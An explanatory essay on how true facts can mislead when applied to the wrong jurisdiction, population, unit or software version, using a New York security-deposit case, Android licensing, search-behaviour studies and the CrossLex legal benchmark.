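# True facts that do not fit the case: wrong jurisdiction, population, units or version

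## What it means for a true fact not to fit the case

An answer can be wrong for the person who asked even though every fact in it is true. A deadline may come from another state's law, or a dose may be for an adult when the patient is a child. A laboratory value may be in a unit the reader's hospital does not use, and a software command may work only in a version the user replaced years ago. These errors are hard to catch because anyone who looks up the fact will find it correct.

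For example, a tenant in New York City has moved out of an apartment with no rent regulation and asks a chatbot when the landlord must return the deposit. The chatbot replies that the landlord has 21 days from the day the tenant leaves, and it cites section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code.

This accurately describes California law. A landlord has 21 calendar days after the tenant moves out to send an itemized statement and whatever remains of the deposit, according to the current text of the section reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 414*. California amended the section in October 2025, but the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 414* (2025) describes changes to how landlords return the money and deliver the statement, and no change to the deadline.

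New York has a shorter limit of fourteen days for both the statement and the money, set by Section 7-108 of its General Obligations Law (New York State Senate, *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*). A landlord who misses that deadline forfeits any right to keep part of the deposit.

Suppose the tenant paid a deposit of $2,000 and left on June 1, and the landlord wants $700 for a broken door. New York's deadline falls on June 15, and California's would fall on June 22. On June 21 the landlord hands over a statement and a check for $1,300. A tenant who trusts the chatbot thinks the statement came in time and will, at most, dispute the price of the door. But the landlord lost the right to keep any of the deposit six days earlier and owes the full $2,000. New York Appellate Digest (2024) reports a real case in which the landlord's statement was also six days late,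 arriving on about day twenty, which would have been on time in California. The appellate opinion, New York Courts' *Cohen v Abruzzo*, treats the fourteen-day rule as a condition a landlord must meet before using deposit money for repairs.

### Terms and notation

The asker's *case* is the parts of their situation that the answer depends on, such as where they are, who is affected, what units they read or which version they use. For a rental deposit, these are mainly where the home is, what kind of tenancy it was and when it ended. Someone who now lives in New York and asks about an apartment they gave up in Oakland therefore needs California's rule. The *scope* of a fact is the range of places, people, units, dates or versions for which it holds. A *mismatch* is a true fact used for a case outside its scope.

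Anyone who turns a fact into advice also claims that the case falls within the fact's scope. This claim is the *application step*, and answers often leave it unstated. *Lookup* means checking a statement by searching for the same statement in a reliable source.

In symbols, let F be a fact, S its scope and c the case. An answer that rests on F is right for the asker only if two conditions hold:

1. F is true on S.
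2. c lies in S.

For the New York tenant, F is "the landlord must return the deposit within 21 calendar days", S is residential tenancies in California, and c is an apartment in New York. The first condition holds because F is true of California tenancies, but the second fails because the apartment is not in California. Looking up the deadline tests only the first condition.

A rule may apply to only some people within a state. For years New York's fourteen-day rule did not cover rent-stabilized apartments, whose rents the city or state regulates. *Security Deposit Return Requirements Expanded to Cover Rent-Regulated Tenants* (O'Toole, 2025) reports that the governor signed a law on October 16, 2025, extending the rule to them. The bill's summary in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S952B* (2025) gives the same fourteen days, and the New York State Assembly (2025) lists November 15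 as the effective date. So if a tenant left a stabilized apartment that September and read that New York landlords have fourteen days, the rule was for the right state but did not apply to them, though it did apply to unregulated tenants in the same building. Section 7-108 also excludes assisted living providers and some retirement communities, among others.

### Questions with more than one true answer

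Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, gave an early formal treatment of this dependence. They objected that the usual tests of question-answering systems relied on unstated assumptions about when and where someone was asking. They proposed a triple of question, context and answer, in which the answer is the correct one for that question in that context. A context has a type, either time or place, and a value, such as a date or a country. The correct answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1 October 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. A question is context-dependent if its correct answer differs between at least two values of the context. In the notation above, the scope of an answer is the set of contexts in which it is the correct answer to the question.

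Zhang and Choi estimate that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard research collection of questions people typed into Google, are context-dependent. The share among everyday questions may well be higher, at least where place is concerned, because the annotators who build such collections often reject place-dependent questions as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi found so few of these that they had to make their own by deleting place names from questions that included them.

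They also remark that even human annotators often need extensive background knowledge to spot a context-dependent question. In their example, only someone who knows Kazakhstan's history can tell whether the date matters when naming its capital. Similarly, a reader can't tell from the wording of the tenant's question, "when must my landlord return my deposit", that the deadline varies by state.

Their experiments also give a rough measure of how often these mismatches happen. The researchers gave questions with the place left out to a system that searches Wikipedia before answering. It gave the correct answer for the intended place 6.1% of the time, but an answer that was correct for at least one of the places on record 22.6% of the time, so most of its correct answers were correct for a different place. When the researchers added the place to the question, the two figures rose to 25.0% and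 30.7%, so some answers still belonged to another place. These systems were weak by today's standards, and the percentages are no guide to current models. The gap between the two figures in each pair is still useful because it separates answers that are true of another place from answers that are true of none of the places on record.

SituatedQA covers only time and place, one at a time, and leaves the question of *who* is asking to later work. Patients, units and software versions fit the same scheme, each as a different type of context.

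### Other errors in an answer to the same tenant

A mismatch is easy to confuse with other faults, so it helps to hold the tenant fixed and vary the error.

| Error | Answer to the New York tenant | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | "14 days", citing a New York decision that no court issued | The number is right, but the source does not exist |
| False statement | "In California, landlords have 30 days" | False even of California |
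| Misquotation | Section 7-108, with "twenty-one days" inside the quotation marks | The statute reads "fourteen days" |
| Omission | "14 days", and nothing about late landlords | True and applicable, but the tenant does not learn about the forfeiture |
| Mismatch | "21 days", citing section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code | True of California, but the apartment is in New York |

The last answer is false, since *this* landlord does not have 21 days, and most mismatches do end in a false conclusion. They differ from plain factual errors in where the falsehood enters. In the second row, the fact itself is false. In the last row, the error lies in applying a true fact to this landlord, so a better source on California law would not repair the answer.

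*Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction between types of legal error. It classifies the claim that the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1964 as a factual inaccuracy (the year was 1954) and puts the misapplication of legal principles in a separate category. Its example of misapplication is applying Miranda rights, which protect suspects in police custody, to a civil tax dispute.

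Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and scored correctness separately from *groundedness*, the relation between an answer and its cited sources. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents the system was given, even if they are irrelevant. The California answer meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues adopted a stricter one for law. If a tool reaches a correct answer but cites documents from the wrong jurisdiction, they call the answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination.

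They also judge that a real source that doesn't support an answer is potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because it is harder to spot. A reader has to open the source, understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. Automatic checkers have a similar weakness. The best citation-checking agent in *Legal Hallucination* reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched case names, but struggled with misquotations and misrepresented content. A true fact that doesn't fit the case is probably even harder to catch, since the source is real and the answer may report it accurately.

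This matters most for people who judge AI answers outside their own expertise. An *evaluator* is a person or model that judges an answer, sometimes to produce a training signal for an AI system. Ordinary users are in much the same position. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from Czechia, the United Kingdom and California in which growing numbers of people turn to chatbots for legal information on personal matters. An evaluator who knows nothing about tenancy law and searches for the chatbot's claim will soon find California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, which gives the same 21 days, and may reasonably mark the answer correct. To catch the error, the evaluator would have to suspect that the deadline varies by state, which outsiders tend not to know. If the verdict is then used in training, it rewards the system for giving California's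 deadline to a New Yorker.

### Hard cases

Suppose the New York tenant instead asks how large a deposit a landlord may demand. The chatbot answers "one month's rent" and again cites California's section 1950.5. New York's general limit is also one month's rent, so the figure is correct, but the answer is still a mismatch. The conditions above concern an answer that rests on a fact, and California's cap doesn't support a claim about New York, even when the two states agree. Magesh and colleagues likewise warn that a response can be correct but improperly grounded.

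The distinction matters in practice because the two laws have different exceptions. California lets some small landlords take two months' rent if they are individuals, or companies made up of individuals, who own no more than two rental properties with no more than four units in total. Section 7-108 has no such exception. A tenant of a small landlord who reads further into the California statute will wrongly conclude that a demand for two months' rent is lawful. A grader who compared only the number with an answer key would have passed the reply that sent the tenant to that statute.

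Suppose an answer to a tenant in New York begins, "In California, the landlord has 21 days". The statement is true and says where it applies. Whether it is a mismatch depends on how the answer uses it. If the answer adds that New York has its own rule, which the tenant should look up, it is incomplete, but it doesn't apply California's rule to the tenant's case. If it instead tells the tenant to wait until June 22, it visibly applies the wrong state's rule.

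The difficult version stops after the first sentence. It makes no claim about New York, but answering a question with a fact normally implies that the fact bears on the question, so it seems fairest to call this a mismatch too. It is a milder one because the answer names California, which gives the tenant a chance to notice. The chatbot's original answer is close to this version, since it cited the California Civil Code by name. Naming the state helps more if the tenant knows that landlord and tenant law differs from state to state.

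Most people would type "When does my landlord have to return my deposit?" without naming a place. This is an *underspecified question*: it omits a detail on which the right answer depends. The question is still about an apartment in a particular place, and any answer that gives a single number relies on a *default scope*, meaning the place, population, unit or version assumed when the question doesn't specify one. Zhang and Choi saw such defaults in their experiments. When the question named no place, their search-based system was right 23.8% of the time if the intended country was the United States, 10.0% for India and 2.9% for rarely mentioned places. The first two figures rest on only 42 and 20 questions, but the order is what one would expect if the system most often assumed that the asker was American.

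Under the definition, whether an answer to an underspecified question is a mismatch depends on where the asker lives, not on the wording. Curran and colleagues asked several models a deposit question that named Los Angeles as the city. One reply was almost exactly the New York tenant's answer, 21 days under section 1950.5. Their lawyers found only a small fault in it, a reference to subdivision (g)(1) when the rule was in (h)(1). Without the city in the question, a tenant in Los Angeles and a tenant in New York could send the same words and receive the same reply. It would be right for the Los Angeles tenant and a mismatch for the New York tenant, and an evaluator who had only the text could not tell which of them had asked.

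## Why looking up the facts does not reveal the mismatch

Anyone who looks up the 21-day deadline will confirm it, whichever of the two tenants asked. Searching harder for the same statement would not help. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People often check an answer by lookup, which tests only the statements in it.
2. Reliable sources state limited facts truly, often without repeating the limits in every sentence.
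3. Whether the case falls within those limits is a claim about the asker, and no public page describes the asker.
4. A query built from the answer's words returns pages that share the answer's scope.

If these premises are right, looking up a fact will confirm it whether or not it fits the case. But ordinary searches do sometimes reveal the missing limit on where the fact applies, such as its jurisdiction or version, so each premise needs to be tested against the best objection to it.

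### The line that a lookup tests

Advice that rests on a general fact can be written as a syllogism, an argument that applies a rule to a particular case. Most of Android, the phone operating system, is under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets a company sell a modified version without publishing its changes. Android's changes to the Linux kernel, the core that controls the hardware, are under GPLv2, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make the source code available. In an invented example, an engineer at a tablet maker has changed a driver in the kernel and asks a chatbot whether the company must release the code. The chatbot replies that Android is under Apache 2.0, so the company can keep its changes private.

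| Line | Content | Does a lookup test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A company may sell modified Apache-licensed Android code without publishing its changes | Yes |
| Classification of the case | The engineer's driver is Apache-licensed Android code | No |
| Conclusion | The company may sell the modified driver without publishing its changes | No |

The rule is true, but the classification is false because the driver is part of the kernel. A company that acts on the conclusion will breach GPLv2 when it ships the tablets. The engineer can confirm the rule in a minute by reading the license, but can't look up the conclusion because nobody has written about this driver. A checker therefore naturally turns to the rule, which other people have written about. In the earlier notation, the rule is the claim that F is true on S, and the classification is the claim that c lies in S.

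The two licenses come from an example in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A document on the kernel license correctly answers a question about kernel patches, but it can mislead a system asked which license covers most Android software. Since the document is identical in both uses, a checker that inspects only the document cannot tell the good use from the bad one.

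### What people do when they check

Comparing AI output with other sources is a common way to check it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, and 25% described comparing it with other sources. One respondent searches Google for "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying". Another visits other websites to see if the information is consistent. People who check this way can stop as soon as they find a source that agrees, which they will do quickly if the fact is true.

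People often ask for help with checking by using a short phrase such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 public replies in which users of the social network X used such phrases to ask its AI assistant, Grok, about a post. These were a 10% sample from January and February 2026, which implies nearly half a million such requests in two months. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Because the researchers selected the replies by these phrases, the sample cannot show what share of all checking takes this form. It does show that people make such requests, and the question "Is this true?" doesn't indicate who is asking or what they will use the answer for.

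Automatic checkers can work in much the same way. The simplest design tested in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim as its only search query.

The best objection is that people also check in other ways. Some survey respondents ask a human expert, and some check whether the answer is relevant to their question. A software lawyer who heard the engineer's question would probably ask which part of Android the company had changed. Checks like these can catch a mismatch, and the argument does not apply to them.

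But something has to prompt them. In the same survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The reply about Apache 2.0 would not look suspicious or absurd to an outsider, or contradict what they know. Kelley and colleagues worry that people who wait for something suspicious will skip the check when the errors are hard to spot.

### Limits that appear once on a page

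Writers usually put the limits of a rule in a title, a definitions section or the opening paragraph, since a manual that repeated the model number in every sentence would be unreadable. Someone who reads a sentence from the middle of the page in a search result may therefore not see those limits, even though the sentence is accurate in its original context.

However, many pages display their state or version prominently. The California courts' guide to deposits has the state in its title, and Android's licensing guide lists the kernel patches as an exception. Anyone who opens such a page and reads around the matching sentence can see the limit. This is a weakness in the second premise, and it probably explains many of the mismatches that people do notice.

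But a model that sees a rule's limit may not check the case against it. Fan and colleagues added accurate documents, which openly stated the scope of each rule, to the material that AI systems consult, and the systems often applied a rule outside its scope. The researchers then asked the same models directly whether the rule applied. For 76.2% of the answers that had followed the misapplied rule, the model correctly judged that the rule did not apply, so the models could mostly read the limit correctly but did not act on it while answering.

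People can make the same mistake for a more ordinary reason. Suppose the engineer reads that *most* Android software is under Apache 2.0. The word "most" implies an exception, but an engineer who does not know that the kernel is the exception will probably assume that the driver is under Apache 2.0 too.

### A claim about the asker

"The file we changed is part of the kernel" is a fact about one company's code. Public pages usually describe kinds of code, just as a statute describes kinds of tenancy and a dosing table describes kinds of patient. The company may have posted its code in a public repository, and a city's records may show what sort of building an apartment is in, but the checker can use these records only if it knows which company or apartment the question is about. An assistant with access to the engineer's files could find the driver's location there, but it would then be examining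 the case rather than looking up the fact.

A better objection, and a correct one, is that a checker can also look up the rules about scope. An engineer who knows that the driver is in the kernel can search for the kernel's license and find GPLv2 at once. An engineer who is unsure whether the driver counts as part of the kernel can read about how Android organizes its source code. Every general statement needed to fill in the second line of the syllogism can be looked up, including the statement that the kernel has its own license. Only the particular fact of which file the company changed has to come from the engineer.

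The asker and an outside evaluator are therefore likely to lack different information. The engineer knows which file it was but may not know that this affects the license. An evaluator who has read about Android licensing knows that it does, but cannot see the file.

### How the wording of a query shapes the results

Search systems rank pages partly by the words they share with the query. The chatbot's reply contains "Android" and "Apache 2.0" but not "kernel", so a query built from it favors pages about Apache 2.0 over pages about the kernel's license. Some instructions for automatic checking allow no other kind of query. For example, the prompt in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, forbids queries about anything except the claims under review.

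Two groups of experiments measured how much wording influences a search. Neither involved mismatches, so they provide evidence about the mechanism behind the fourth premise, but not about how often that mechanism causes a mismatch to be missed.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In six of them, 1,658 people searched Google with a phrase randomly assigned from an opposing pair, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and then rated their own opinion. On every topic, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of the phrases they had used, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). Because the phrases were assigned at random, earlier opinions cannot explain the difference.

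The search phrase might have influenced people, whatever the results said. To test this, the researchers showed 251 people identical results about caffeine but told different groups that the results came from different searches. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the results, rather than the phrase, had influenced people.

Other studies in the series suggest that people write slanted queries without meaning to. In one, 713 participants each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The direction of their search terms correlated with what they already believed (r = 0.34), but only 8% said they were trying to confirm a belief. In a study of 130 people, those who ran a second search about caffeine ended with beliefs at least as close to their starting ones as those who searched once. Slanted searches can also affect behavior. Among 346 students in the Netherlands,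 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

This is good evidence that an honest search can return pages that share the query's assumptions, but those assumptions concern which side of a debate is right. The researchers' balanced query, "caffeine health benefits and risks", brings in the other side but still gives no information about who is drinking the coffee. The researchers also make an exception for specific facts, such as the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower, where a broader search may only add irrelevant pages. License terms and filing deadlines are similarly specific, so the broader search that worked for opinions about caffeine may do little for them unless it extends to other places or other parts of the software.

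*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on something closer to a lookup. People judged recent news articles, with and without being asked to search online first. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles served as the right answers. Searching made people 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, depending on the experiment.

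In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what participants typed and the first ten results that Google returned. About 9% of the queries were just the headline or web address of the article. Of the queries that used the headline or address of a false article, 77% brought up at least one unreliable news site, against 21% of other queries. Much of the gap remained after the researchers removed the original article from the results (57% against 18%). One of the articles warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that full phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site. None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Participants chose their own words, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline, so these figures isolate the effect of wording less cleanly than random assignment would.

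As with mismatch, distinctive words from a claim tend to retrieve pages by people who make the same claim. The two cases differ in the quality of those pages. Participants whose results came only from very reliable news sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. That protection would not help the engineer, who would be reading accurate pages from the best possible source. Searching also does not always strengthen belief in false content. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it. Good pages contradict false content, so a search can expose it, but they do not contradict a true fact from the wrong scope.

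### Searching the question instead of the answer

One way around the fourth premise is to ignore the answer and search the original question. The engineer might type "do we have to publish changes to an Android driver". This search includes the word "driver", which the chatbot's reply did not, so it may well bring up pages about the kernel. A question can include details missing from the answer, and searching it is often better than looking for pages that agree with the answer. How much better depends on whether the question includes the detail that decides the answer.

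In a small study, *The User Experience of the Internet as a Legal Help Service* (Hagan, 2016) gave participants five minutes online to decide how to respond to a fictional eviction notice in California. They had no chatbot reply to check, so they all searched for the problem itself. Many included the state or city in their search, as in "California State eviction laws", and reached sites for the right place. Several left the place out and landed on general housing pages or on sites for other states, such as Maine and Wisconsin, without realizing that the law there might not apply to them. A site for Maine tenants presumably mentions Maine, which suggests that people can miss the mismatch even when the page names the state. Participants rated their confidence that they knew their rights at 79 out of 100 on average, though this figure includes those who had found California's law.

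Of 36 people who described the sites they had visited, only three had gone to another state's government site, and four to the site of a community group outside California. Most people reached sites for the right state, mainly by naming the state.

A search engine can also fill in a missing place from the location of the phone or computer. Perreault, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results*, tested how well this works. During the American elections of autumn 2022, they ran 161 queries that named no place, such as "sample ballot for my county", with the browser's location set to each of 786 towns and cities. They collected 3.45 million pages of results. Of the state, county and local government sites that appeared, 71% served somewhere else. Some of these were only a county away, but 58% of the state government sites belonged to other states. Maryland's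 website was among the ten that appeared most often, although none of the 786 places was in Maryland.

The order of the results was more encouraging, with sites for the right place at a median rank of third and sites for the wrong place at seventh. When both kinds appeared on the same page, the right one came first 84% of the time, so someone who clicks the top result would do much better than you would expect from the 71% figure. Still, about a fifth of the pages had government sites for the wrong place and none for the right one. *Does Googling Justice Work?* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2023), an audit of Google's responses to common legal questions, also lists results from the wrong jurisdiction among the problems found. Search engines have changed since these audits, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

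Better location data would not solve the problem for everyone. Google uses the searcher's location, which helps a tenant checking a rule about their own home. But an evaluator in California who checks an answer for someone in New York will get results suited to California. Location data does not help the engineer either, because no phone reports which part of Android a company has changed.

### What survives of the argument

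The argument holds in a narrower form than the four premises suggest. Let *a* be the text of the answer, *W* the pages on the public web, and L(*a*, *W*) the verdict of a lookup. Suppose a second engineer, who has changed an Apache-licensed calendar app, receives the same reply about Apache 2.0. As with the two tenants, the reply is right for one asker and wrong for the other. But *a* and *W* are the same for both engineers, so the verdict is also the same, and a plain yes or no must be wrong for one of them. A better search engine would not change this. If both engineers also sent the same question *q*, including *q* in the check would not help either.

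A checker could avoid the mismatch by answering "it depends on which part of Android you changed", which is correct for both engineers. Public pages contain everything needed to write that reply, but the checker has to look for reasons why a true statement might not apply, for instance by searching for exceptions to Android's usual license. Something other than the answer would have to make the checker suspect an exception. Once the engineer names the driver, one more ordinary search settles the question.

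A lookup, then, is limited by whether one knows which detail matters and what its value is in this case. Search can often show which detail matters to someone who thinks to ask. Many people with legal questions don't think to ask, and IAALS, a justice research institute at the University of Denver, remarks that how much location matters is not always common knowledge. The asker nearly always has to supply the detail's value, either in the original question or in answer to a follow-up.

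### An invented example with 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, 10 contain a false fact and 10 are mismatches. An evaluator looks up the facts in all of them and rejects none of the right answers. The evaluator catches nine of the ten false facts but only one of the ten mismatches, because the page that confirmed the fact in that answer had another country's name at the top.

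| Type of answer | At the start | Lookup rejects | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| False fact | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Mismatch | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The lookup was worth doing because it cut the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 11%. Mismatches rose from half of the errors to nine out of ten. Beyond a certain point, checking the facts more carefully does almost nothing to reduce the error rate. If the evaluator had caught the last false fact too, 9 of the remaining 89 answers would still be wrong, which is about 10%.

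The exact share depends on the assumptions. If there are *f* false facts and *m* mismatches, and the lookup catches a fraction *p* of the first and *r* of the second, the share of mismatches among the errors left is

m(1 − r) / [f(1 − p) + m(1 − r)].

With the numbers above, mismatches make up 9/10 of the remaining errors. If the batch had two mismatches instead of ten, they would still make up about 64% of the remaining errors on average. If evaluators noticed half of the ten mismatches, the share would be 5/6. Mismatches make up a larger share of the remaining errors than of the original ones whenever *r* is smaller than *p*, and the four premises give reason to expect that it usually is.

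*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) offers a loose comparison. Experts examined 100 claims about European heart guidelines that an automatic verifier had accepted, and found five errors but no invented medical content. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of 3.2% among all accepted claims. One error was about scope, extending advice on low-risk exercise to people with genotypes that the guideline does not include. The others were small but plainly false details, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170. The experts judged the claims without reference to any patient, so they would also have accepted a correct recommendation given to the wrong patient.

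## Jurisdiction: real law from the wrong place

A 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, and a parent asks a chatbot whether the contract is valid. In China, the answer may depend on whether a guardian ratifies the purchase. In California, the minor may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, it may need a parent's consent, given before or after the purchase. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how the same facts can lead to different legal results. A parent in Munich who receives the California answer will think that cancelling is up to the child, when the contract may have no force unless the parent approves.

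### What decides which law applies

Knowing the country is often not enough. Ryan and Hardie point out in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice* that the rules on renting a home differ between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, so an answer about "UK law" may not apply to any particular tenant.

In a federal country, the level of government that makes a rule depends on the subject. Australia has a national employment statute, the Fair Work Act, but each state writes its own tenancy law. An employee who moves from Sydney to Melbourne will usually be covered by the same employment law but a different tenancy law. When Curran and colleagues tested chatbots on everyday legal problems, they named a city in each prompt because the answers to planning and traffic questions can depend on a council's rules.

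Federal law can also vary by region, because American federal appeals courts cover regions called circuits, and two circuits can disagree about the same statute. Federal law bars people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this law violated the Constitution. Until the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, a correct account of the statute was a poor guide to the law in those three states. Magesh and colleagues report that in their tests that spring, a commercial research tool, Ask Practical Law AI, wrongly replied that people under such orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. But the article it cited described the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

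A special rule can also override the general one within a single place. New York's old exception for rent-stabilized apartments was one such rule, and many countries have separate rules for consumer loans, commercial leases or public employees. A legal fact fits the asker only if it fits on all these counts, so a question that names the state may still lack details needed to answer it.

### Why foreign law looks like local law

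Statutes from different places look much alike. New South Wales, Ontario and Ireland each have a Residential Tenancies Act. A tenant in Toronto who reads a section of the New South Wales Act will see the title they expect, numbered subsections and notice periods in days. An Ontario lawyer might notice an unfamiliar section number or term, but most tenants have never read their own tenancy law, so they have nothing to compare the section with.

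Ryan and Hardie, who teach law at the Open University in the United Kingdom, ran an early test of how chatbots answer ordinary legal questions from British users. They asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT (3.5 and 4), Microsoft Bing and Google Bard six questions on family, employment, consumer and housing law, of the kind their free online law clinic receives. The chatbots often based their first answers on American law, and often didn't make this obvious. For most of the questions, the researchers had to ask "is there any English law that covers this problem?" before the chatbot gave an answer based on English law.

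The follow-up shows that the chatbots could draw on some English law but defaulted to American law. One sentence was enough to get answers about the right country, though these were not always good and a few relied on repealed law, which is a problem of date. Ryan and Hardie knew to write that sentence because they expected English law and could see that they hadn't received it. They write that a user without legal knowledge would probably assume the first answer described their local law. The same follow-up could also mislead a tenant in Cardiff, since Wales has its own rules on renting.

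This test was small, and its results are dated, since Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024. The concern remained in October 2025, when the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* told judges in England and Wales that chatbots' "view" of the law is "often based heavily on US and historic law". It added that some chatbots purport to distinguish this from the law of England and Wales. The guidance gives no figures, so it shows that the error worried senior judges but not how often it occurs. It was still the latest edition on October 9, 2026, according to the Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of that date.

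The guidance also lists signs that someone may have used AI to write a document for the court. Several of them would equally suggest that the law came from the wrong place:

- references to unfamiliar cases, or unfamiliar citations, sometimes from the United States
- parties who cite different bodies of case law on the same issue
- arguments that don't match the judge's general understanding of the law
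- American spelling or overseas cases

Most of these signs help only readers who already know the local law. Every citation is unfamiliar to a tenant. American spelling is the only clue a layperson could easily spot, but it disappears if the chatbot writes British English for a British user, and it doesn't help a New Yorker who is given California's rule. The judiciary notes that people without lawyers rarely have the skills to check what a chatbot tells them about the law.

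### The same facts under three legal systems

CrossLex, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether models keep legal systems apart. The researchers chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law that arise in China, California and Germany alike. For each issue they wrote seven sets of facts containing no hint of the place, and recorded the legal result in each of the three jurisdictions. From these 385 sets of facts they built 6,149 questions of three kinds:

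- **Named jurisdiction.** The question specifies one of the three places, and the model picks the correct conclusion for it.
- **Combination.** Each option gives a conclusion for China, one for California and one for Germany, and the model picks the option in which all three are correct.
- **Matching.** The model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction.

The wrong options were meant to be tempting. Some reversed the correct result, some applied a rule too broadly, and some took a rule from one jurisdiction and presented it as another's.

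The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, for six of the 17 models. A matching answer counted as correct only if all three assignments were right. The last column shows the average number of wrong assignments when a model failed a matching question. It is calculated from the separate scores for each jurisdiction, assuming that those scores cover the same questions.

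| Model | Named jurisdiction | Combination | Matching | Wrong assignments per failed matching question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 46.2 | 70.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Yang and colleagues call the drop in the matching task a "binding gap". They interpret it to mean that a model can recognize plausible legal conclusions and still fail to match each one to the right legal system. Much of the gap may come from the form of the task, but if GPT-5.6 really confused the three systems more than half the time, its comparisons between countries would be unreliable.

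### How much of the gap comes from the format

The strict scoring explains very little of the drop. If GPT-5.6 had a 99.6% chance of getting each jurisdiction right, independently of the others, it would get all three right 0.996³ = 98.8% of the time, about one point lower than its score on a single jurisdiction. Its actual score fell by 56 points. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation predicts 95.0%, but the actual score was 86.9%.

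The combination task is more revealing, because a model should need to know which conclusion belongs to which place to choose the correct option. GPT-5.6 chose correctly 98.1% of the time. The matching task requires much the same knowledge, but the model has to assemble the combination itself. The combination task is easier than it looks. The tiny Qwen3.5-2B scored 46.2% when asked about one jurisdiction and 70.7% when it had to be right about three, which makes sense only if the options contained clues. For example, a model that knows German law could discard every option with the wrong German conclusion and might have only one left. So high scores on the combination task do not prove that a model can distinguish all three systems.

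The errors are the best evidence. Someone who confuses two legal systems will usually get one or two of the three assignments wrong, and Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B failed in roughly this way. When GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, they nearly always got all three wrong, including jurisdictions on which they had scored at least 98.7% when asked directly. This looks more like trouble with the answer format, such as labels in an unexpected order or a reply that the scoring program could not read, than confusion about German law.

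Yang and colleagues' method of selecting questions supports the same conclusion. Before legal reviewers saw a question, three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had to agree on its answer and cite suitable sources. It would be strange if the immediate successors to those two models lacked the knowledge to answer more than half of the matching questions that passed this filter.

Some of the gap is probably real. The researchers wrote some sets of facts to produce different outcomes in the three places, and these were especially important for the matching questions, so the legal content may also be harder. The errors of Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max look like genuine confusion, so their scores are a better guide to the difficulty than the 43.7% and 40.5%. The Claude and Qwen scores suggest that strong models from the summer of 2026 made at least one wrong assignment in roughly 13%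 to 28% of such comparisons. Reading the raw answers of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would show how much of their gap is an artifact.

### What changes when the asker names the place

For most people, the scores for a named jurisdiction matter more than the matching scores, because a tenant or a parent needs the law of one place. These scores are encouraging, since the wrong options included rules from the other jurisdictions and GPT-5.6, which scored 99.6%, almost never chose them. The parent in Munich could greatly reduce the risk of a mismatch by adding "in Germany" to the question.

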